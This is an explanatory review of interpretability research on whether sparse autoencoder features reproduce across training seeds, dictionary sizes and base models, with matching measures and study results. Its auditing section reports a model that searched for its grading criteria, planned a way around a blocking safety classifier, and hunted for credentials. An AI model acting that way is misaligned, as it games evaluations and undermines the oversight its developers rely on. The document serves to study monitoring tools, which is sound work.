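# Do learned features stay the same across training seeds, dictionary sizes and model versions?

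## What is a learned feature, and what would it mean for one to be stable?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at what happens inside it. Since about 2023, much of this research has studied "features", which are properties of the input, or of the network's own computation, that researchers identify from the network's internal numbers. A feature might be "this text is in German" or "this code is unsafe". Someone who trusts a list of features can use it to check a model for unwanted behaviour. Part of that trust rests on the assumption that making the list again would give much the same result.

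### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, each activation has 768 entries.

The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time. Researchers call an entry a neuron, at least in layers where the network processes each entry separately. Some neurons have a recognisable job, such as detecting curves in an image, but many do not. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

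Their explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons. On this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly so. If most features are absent most of the time, the network can use these extra directions with only a little interference when two features occur together. Each neuron then takes part in several features, which is why it seems to respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the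 network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with some overlap.

Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and blames the muddled neurons of that early image network on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools for reading them. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, auditors could read a model's neurons directly, without training a separate tool to find them. It is uncertain how widely the result applies. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a generally sympathetic reply, testingthewaters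 (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures. Most research on whether features are stable has assumed superposition and used a second network to undo it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

That second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE takes an activation x, a vector of n numbers, converts it into a usually much longer vector f of m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

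f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each of the m rows of W_enc measures how well the activation matches one pattern, and the function σ sets weak matches to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each of the m columns of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the columns whose entries in f are above zero, each scaled by its entry, plus a constant offset b_dec. An encoder row and its matching decoder column form a latent. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, which has size m. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. In all eight, only about 35 to 44 latents were active on an average token.

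Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, S(f), grows as f becomes less sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Some versions add a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

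SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking values that ought to be large.
- TopK SAEs do without the penalty and keep only the k largest values for each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training, so that one token can use more than k latents and another fewer, and switch to a fixed threshold afterwards.
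- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, zero everything below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

The training loss measures sparsity and reconstruction accuracy as stand-ins for whether latents correspond to something the model uses. It can't measure that directly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. As an extreme case, they describe an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing about the model.

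### Latents and features

Because what the SAE optimises differs from what researchers want from it, it is useful to distinguish latents from features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use "latent" for the unit of the SAE, a row of the encoder and its counterpart in the decoder, and "feature" for the concept that the latent may represent. Anyone with the SAE's weights can confirm that a latent exists, but the claim that it represents a particular feature can be false.

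Researchers use the term more loosely than this. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably, depending on context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also calls the SAE's unit a feature, and so has to treat how such features relate to human concepts as a separate question. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any. They wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

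The label that links a latent to a feature usually comes from examples of the latent's activity. Paulo and Belrose showed a language model 40 samples of a latent's activity, asked for a short explanation, and tested whether the model could use it to tell text that activates the latent from text that does not. The explanations scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and only a quarter scored above 0.8. So a label is a rough summary, and two latents with the same label may fire on somewhat different text.

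SAEs also differ from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations, using labelled examples of a concept they chose beforehand.

### What an auditor does with a feature

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model deceives its users. The auditor trains an SAE on the model's activations, finds a latent that fires on passages about lying, and labels it "deception". The auditor then gives the model several hundred tasks and watches that latent. If it fires while the model tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the auditor has reason to look closer. If it never fires, the auditor may be tempted to report that the model does not deceive.

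Either conclusion can be wrong. The latent may activate because the input is a novel about a con man, or stay inactive because the model represents this particular kind of deception along a direction that the dictionary lacks.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a real audit of this kind. Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and sampled transcripts from the model's training. It flagged any transcript on which one of these latents peaked in the 99th percentile of a reference set. An automated step then discarded uninteresting hits, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and the model found the grading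 criteria.

That is a useful lead, and the transcript confirms that something was wrong. It is less clear what the latent adds. In another case, latents for secrecy and evasion fired as the model planned a way around a safety classifier that had blocked it, although the text did not mention concealment. A second tool, which turns activations into sentences, suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the circumvention but did not show that the model considered it wrong.

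The company also tested latents by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs. In a transcript where the model had been hunting for credentials, strengthening an "unsafe and risky code" latent strongly suppressed the hunt rather than encouraging it, often because the model stopped and refused. A correct label therefore isn't enough to predict how a feature affects behaviour.

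### The hope of a complete list

The audit just described looks only for problems that somebody thought of in advance. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model, because a complete list would also let them rule out dangers nobody had thought to look for. For deception, the claim would be that none of the model's deception features takes part in certain specified computations. They didn't expect to show that a model has no deception features at all, since any model that represents the world well must represent deception somehow. Even the narrower claim covers every deception feature, so it can be trusted only as far as the list is complete.

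Such a list would have to meet three conditions, which Leask and colleagues use to define canonical units. The units must be unique, meaning that no other list would do as well. Otherwise, two auditors could use different lists and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. The units must also be complete, meaning that no feature is missing. Otherwise, the absence of a worrying latent would prove little. Finally, they must be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller units. Otherwise, a latent may combine several things under one label. Leask and colleagues found that a latent for Albert Einstein could be decomposed into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and a "deception" latent might be a similar combination.

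Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find the true features, but Leask and colleagues doubt it. Paulo and Belrose connect the question to stability. They say that the hope of listing every feature seems to presuppose one objective decomposition of the network, and that if there is one and SAEs find it, changing the random seed should make little difference. Disagreement between seeds therefore counts against the hope, but agreement would not prove it, since two SAEs trained in the same way can share the same bias. For example, the sparsity term rewards latents that merge features which occur together, and it does so in every run.

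Large AI labs now put less weight on complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the preceding year. The new priorities there include monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour that it does not put into words. A monitor built on SAE latents can work without a complete list of features, as long as the latents it uses match their labels and continue to do so.

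### Four kinds of change

A feature is stable under a given change if, after the change, some latent still represents it. Four changes matter for an auditor.

The smallest change is a new seed, the number that sets the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose isolated its effect by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed.

The second is a change in the SAE's training data, the text that researchers run through the base model to collect activations. This text may differ from the base model's own training data. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens of web text, while Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs for Pythia, a family of open research models, on 8 billion tokens of Pythia's own training corpus. An SAE trained on text without legal citations is unlikely to learn a latent for them.

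The third is dictionary size. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents may replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related failure, feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

Finally, the base model can change. Its developer may train it further, or the auditor may switch to a different model. In the second case, whether anything carries over depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features.

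Changing an SAE's seed, training data, dictionary size, activation function (ReLU or TopK) or sparsity setting does not change the model being audited. The model's weights stay the same, so the same input produces the same activations and behaviour. If a "deception" latent appears in one dictionary but not in the next, the difference comes entirely from the SAEs, and the model is no more or less deceptive than before.

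When a new version of the base model is released, a lost feature may reflect a real change in the model, which an auditor would want to detect. But if the auditor trains a new SAE on that version, one missing latent doesn't show whether the model lost the feature or the new SAE failed to find it. The number of latents that go missing when only the seed changes provides a baseline. The auditor could keep the old SAE instead, but it wasn't trained on the new version's activations. Even if a latent still fires, its role may have changed. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during Claude Mythos Preview's later training.

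The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. As Paulo and Belrose explain, shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Latent 4,102 in one dictionary therefore has no special connection with latent 4,102 in another, so each of these comparisons requires first working out which latent in one dictionary, if any, corresponds to a given latent in the other.

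## How can one tell whether two dictionaries contain the same feature?

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so an auditor who has found a "deception" latent in one dictionary must search all of a second dictionary for it, and needs a rule for what counts as a match.

Labels are too imprecise to establish that two latents represent the same feature, so most researchers compare decoder directions. Two latents with the same direction add the same vector to the reconstructed activation whenever they fire equally strongly.

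### Best match and one-to-one match

The standard measure of how well two directions a and b agree is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Comparing every latent in one dictionary with every latent in another gives a table of cosines. Here is an invented one for two dictionaries of three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
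|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The simplest rule is to take the largest number in each row. B1 is the best match for both A1, at 0.95, and A2, at 0.85, while the best match for A3 reaches only 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.7, two of the three latents count as shared. The average of the three best matches, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, is 0.77. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to a 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues, the first public report on interpreting models with SAEs.

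This count includes B1 twice. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85. Only one pair now passes 0.7, and the mean falls to 0.62. Pairing B1 with A2 instead would lower the total to 1.65. Real dictionaries have too many possible pairings to try one by one, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without doing so. It is slow on large dictionaries because the work grows with the cube of the number of latents.

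Both answers are valid. If A1 and A2 are two variants of one concept, dictionary B does contain something close to A2, as the first rule implies, but it has only one latent for the pair, which the second rule reflects. The first rule's result also depends on which dictionary the search starts from. Starting from B, the best matches are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.50, so only one of the three latents counts as shared.

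On real SAEs of equal size, one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching have given similar results. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with either rule, because most latents' one-to-one partner was also their nearest neighbour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules picked out nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 means identical). The rules should diverge more when one dictionary is larger, since one-to-one matching must then leave some of its latents without a partner.

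### Where to draw the line

One-to-one matching pairs every latent with another, even if the match is poor, which is why A3 was paired with B3 at 0.50. Researchers therefore need a threshold for counting a pair as a match, and they usually choose 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is not especially close.

The argument for a threshold of this kind is empirical. When Paulo and Belrose plotted the similarities of matched latents from two seeds, they saw a cluster of close matches and a cluster of poor ones. Pairs on either side of 0.7 also differed in how well their interpretations matched. In a pair with similarity 0.75, both latents fired on percent signs, while in a pair with similarity 0.44, one fired on abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks.

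Paulo and Belrose also made the rule stricter by running the one-to-one matching twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. They used both because a latent's encoder row, which determines when it fires, can drift away from its decoder direction during training, even though the two start out equal.

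Both halves of that rule are necessary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, both for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but the average decoder cosine between partners was only 0.454, and only 2.2% of latents passed the 0.7 threshold for both encoder and decoder. In another pair of SAEs for the same model, both matchings agreed on a pair of latents with middling similarity, but one latent fired on medical words, especially about cancer, and the other on mathematical expressions and code. In an example pair with similarity above 0.8, both latents fired on comparatives such as those that come before "than".

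Any fixed threshold for counting two features as the same is partly a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues varied theirs and found that a higher threshold made every type of SAE look less stable but didn't change their ranking by stability. A ranking of SAE types is therefore more reliable than a percentage of shared features.

### Scoring a dictionary and scoring a single latent

Some studies avoid the threshold by reporting an average. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries A and B with m latents each, it is

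PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) · max over M of Σ |aᵢ · bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where M is a one-to-one pairing and the sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in it. This is the mean from the worked example, 0.62, except for the absolute value. Song and colleagues took that from older work on dictionary learning, where a direction can flip its sign as long as its coefficient flips too. In an SAE whose latents never go below zero, a latent and its mirror image push the activation in opposite directions, so the absolute value is slightly generous. With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs. Their largest calculation, on dictionaries of 65,536 latents, took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

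An average similarity doesn't show how many features two dictionaries share. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, so all of them pass the usual threshold. It could also mean that 70% of pairs match perfectly and the other 30% have a cosine of about 0.33, so only 70% pass.

To test whether agreement between runs indicates correctness, Song and colleagues made artificial data from a known dictionary of 16 features, three of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents on it from five seeds. During training, PW-MCC rose and fell with the SAEs' similarity to the true dictionary. The two measures diverged when the SAE had more latents than there were true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true dictionary was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Part of the gap arises because the similarity score covers only the 80 best-matched latents,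 while PW-MCC covers all 160. The rest comes from spare capacity, since several latents can fit the same true feature about equally well and different runs settle on different ones. A low PW-MCC therefore does not prove that a dictionary has missed the true features.

For an auditor who cares about one "deception" latent, an average over the whole dictionary is of limited use anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately. They train one SAE as an anchor and N more on the same data from other seeds, and then count how many of the N contain a close match:

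p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i in the anchor, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder direction of latent j in the k-th other SAE, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run will contain a similar latent. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

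The main experiment used N = 95, and few auditors could do that many runs for a large model. A smaller N gives a much rougher estimate. With N = 4, for example, a latent that reappears in only half of all runs still has a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing in all four. The score also covers only latents that the anchor learned, so it can't reveal features that the anchor missed.

### What chance alone would produce

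To interpret a similarity score, one needs to know what score two unrelated dictionaries would get. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.036 of zero (one divided by the square root of 768). The highest cosine between a given direction and 16,384 random ones is roughly four times that, or a little under 0.15. A cosine of 0.7 between two of the model's latents is therefore too high to be explained by chance alignment between random directions.

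The baseline is higher when activations have fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a formula for the best match among random directions, and its predictions came within 0.03% of measured values. Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113 and has 128-dimensional activations. Their mean maximum cosine similarity levelled off at 0.73, only 2.44 times what random dictionaries score in that space. In the 768-dimensional example, the same 0.73 would be about five times chance.

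The chance score also depends on the measure. One-to-one matching gives random dictionaries a lower score than maximum cosine does, because each latent can be matched only once, while PW-MCC's use of absolute values raises the chance score. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore reports every stability score beside the score that random dictionaries get on the same measure. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs yield ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the ten scores carry less information than ten independent measurements.

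This calibration can reveal that two dictionaries disagree even when the usual training curves suggest that training is finished. In the paper's runs with limited computing power, the similarity between decoders could be within 1.5% of the random baseline when reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving. Liu saw the same in the arithmetic model, where the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. Stopping training when the loss flattened would have produced two accurate dictionaries with almost nothing in common.

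Random directions are too easy a baseline if the learned directions are not spread evenly around zero. Activations in many models have a mean far from zero, and directions that all lean towards it look alike whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from the language model Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between different cluster centres. Subtracting the mean activation removed this bias, lowering the average cosine to 0.002. They found a similar bias in a vision model, where the average cosine was 0.30. Such bias matters most for methods that build their dictionaries from cluster centres.

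### Runs that share a starting point

All these measures assume that the two SAEs started from independent random initialisations. That assumption fails for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues used the collection in 2024 to match latents between neighbouring layers, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed. Two matched latents may therefore have begun as the same random direction, and some of their similarity may be left over from that start. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. The layers may still have features in common, but these SAEs are a poor way to find out.

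Brzozowski and Chung found a similar flaw in tests of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be more stable by building each decoder direction from cluster centres of the data. The original study by Fel and colleagues varied the order of the training data between runs but started every decoder from the same centres. Because the dictionaries were identical before training, their agreement afterwards could not show that separate runs converge. The studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Song and colleagues varied the starting weights and kept the data order fixed. Results from the two designs are not comparable, even when both are described as measuring stability.

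Brzozowski and Chung suggest plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training. Runs that converge start far apart and move closer, whereas the distance between runs with a shared start is at or near zero from the first step. The plot can also show agreement that doesn't last. In Liu's arithmetic model, reviving latents that had stopped firing raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of runs without the revival step.

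Shared starting weights may also have affected the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues between small and large amounts of training data. They print three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both SAEs: 2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507. In dictionaries of at least 16,384 latents, the odds against even one such coincidence would be thousands to one if the runs had started independently. Both SAEs therefore seem to have started from the same weights. If so, some of the 66.6% agreement between encoder and decoder matchings comes from those shared weights, and independent runs would agree less.

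### A network that has learned nothing

Another check is to apply the same procedure to a network that has no learned features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the real one. The SAEs for the real model kept a large group of stable latents over a wide range of thresholds. The SAEs for the random model had far fewer stable latents, and most of their latents were unstable. Evidently, SAE training does not produce stable latents from every input.

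Automatic explanations would not have revealed the difference, because explanations of the random GPT-2's latents could still score highly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had already shown this for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the real models and on several randomised versions, some with newly drawn weights and some with the weights from before training. They had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE and scored the explanations. In many settings the trained and random models scored about the same, especially at the larger sizes. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

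The explanations were correct because latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and Heap and colleagues suggest that it may largely preserve sparse structure already present in the text. The random networks' latents did not shift towards broader concepts in later layers, as the trained networks' latents did, but the usual scores do not measure that shift.

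*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the model. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A convincing label or a successful edit is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. Reappearance across independent seeds is less likely to happen by chance.

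### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A feature that reappears in another dictionary has a similar direction there, but it may still have no causal effect on the model. Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model. An experimental audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), found that among features its SAEs had recovered by the usual measure of similarity, up to 77% were causally inert in a degraded SAE and 9% in an excellent one. Some of the inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

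Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents by removing each one and observing the effect. The base models were the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and found each latent's one-to-one match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

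For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution from every patch at the SAE's layer, ran the rest of the encoder, and recorded the change in its output, δ. Li then restored the original activations, did the same with the matching latent, and recorded the change δ′. The error compares the two over 500 images that neither SAE had trained on:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a match that pushes the output in the same direction but only half as far just passes.

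| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share of all 2,560 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Li chose the limit of 0.25. A limit of 0.1 would lower the first and last shares to 7.5% and 61% but leave the order of the settings unchanged. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This is a weak test, because removing a random direction is very unlikely to have the same effect as removing a learned one. Li also shuffled the matches among trained latents, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed either.

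Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so the rule that Paulo and Belrose use did not exclude any working matches here. But many pairs that satisfied the rule failed the removal test, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. Decoder similarity alone is even less reliable. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder rows, leaving the decoder unchanged. Every latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the matched latents fired on different patches.

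The reason is visible in a formula for the same error measured at the SAE's own layer, before the later layers have run:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable r, the layer error is at least 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.51 even if their activations were exactly proportional. Li fitted a pair of cosine thresholds to predict which pairs pass, and the decoder threshold was 0.96.

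Few of the failed matches seem to be cases where a single latent in one SAE corresponds to several in the other. Li tested this by replacing the match with a weighted combination of the second SAE's latents, fitted to reproduce the first latent's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs that fell short of 0.7 on either cosine, and the combination produced a match for at most 11 of them.

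The layer error can substitute for the full test and takes less compute, because it requires no run through the later layers. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it held up on new images and on a fresh sample of latents. In the original sample it misclassified only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine thresholds. These figures come from vision encoders and from SAEs trained on just 4,000 images, so the pass rates may be quite different for a language model. An auditor who wanted to carry a "deception" latent over to a new dictionary could still screen candidates by layer error, then remove the best one to see how the output changes. The second step is worth doing for any latent that matters, because a pair can pass at the layer and still differ in its effect on the output. One of Li's pairs had a layer error of 0.178, well within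 the limit, but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it.

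## How much of a dictionary survives retraining from another seed?

Li's removal test has so far covered only vision encoders. For language models, most of the evidence comes from comparing the directions of latents. Four studies from 2026 supply much of it. Their main results, all for TopK SAEs or the BatchTopK variant, look far apart:

| Study | Base model | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
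| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Share of latents with a match in one other SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B | Share of latents with a match in one other SAE | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Average cosine of matched pairs (PW-MCC) | 0.82 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average reappearance probability | 0.75 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Share of latents that match between SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens | 29% |

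### From two seeds to ninety-six

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M. Only 42% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the missing latents, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1.3% would have no match in any of the eight, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one SAE also fell along a curve that levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never have a match, although nine SAEs are few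 to extrapolate from.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, which let them measure these differences for individual latents. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on GPT-2's layer 7 activations for 1 billion tokens. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between, so whether an auditor finds one of those features depends on the SAE's seed.

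Song and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between matched latents. To check whether similar directions had similar explanations, they had a language model explain each latent and then rate how alike each pair's explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the ratings rose steadily through the ranges in between.

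### Why the figures differ

The 42% from Paulo and Belrose and the 52% from Gerasimov and colleagues measure different things. A latent counts towards the 42% if it recurs in one other SAE, but it counts towards the 52% only if it recurs in at least 95% of 95 others, which is much harder. The 42% should be compared with the average reappearance probability of 0.75, which is the share of one SAE's latents that a typical second SAE would also contain. The gap to explain is therefore between 42% and 75%.

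Song and colleagues' average also allows a rough estimate of the share of matched latents with a cosine above 0.7. In the pair of SAEs whose similarities they list, 83% of matched latents had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can have exceeded 0.7. For the average to be 0.82, at least about 54% must have done so. Their SAEs therefore also agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose, at least in their decoder directions.

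Part of the gap comes from the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose test both the encoder and the decoder, while the other two groups test only the decoder. It is unclear how many matches the encoder test removes.

The SAEs also decomposed different parts of the model. Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs decomposed the output of an MLP, the feedforward block in each transformer layer. The other groups' SAEs decomposed the residual stream, the running total to which each MLP adds its output. This difference could affect the overlap between seeds, though not in a predictable direction. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

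How much of a dictionary survives also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 22% of latents as unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Their main comparison gives 10% for layer 7, so differences of a point or two mean little. In Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the earliest layers and the last one.

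The studies disagree about how dictionary size affects stability. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell as the dictionary grew. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%. On Gemma-2-2B, it stayed below 5% at all three layers they tried, but the stable share fell at each layer by 6 to 17 percentage points. A larger dictionary is often less stable, but its size alone doesn't predict by how much.

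A larger base model doesn't necessarily mean less agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the lowest agreement in their largest model, Llama, but its SAE also had four times as many latents as Pythia's. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.5 to 4% of latents were unstable for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 to 22% for the much smaller GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs overlapped less across seeds when more latents could be active on each token. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same effect in theirs, where raising k from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Song and colleagues got their 0.82 at k = 20, the sparsest setting they tried, which probably raised the figure.

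### What longer training changes

Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement, even though they trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for Gerasimov and colleagues and 500 million for Song and colleagues. Within each study, more training made the dictionaries more alike, so training length can't explain Paulo and Belrose's lower agreement.

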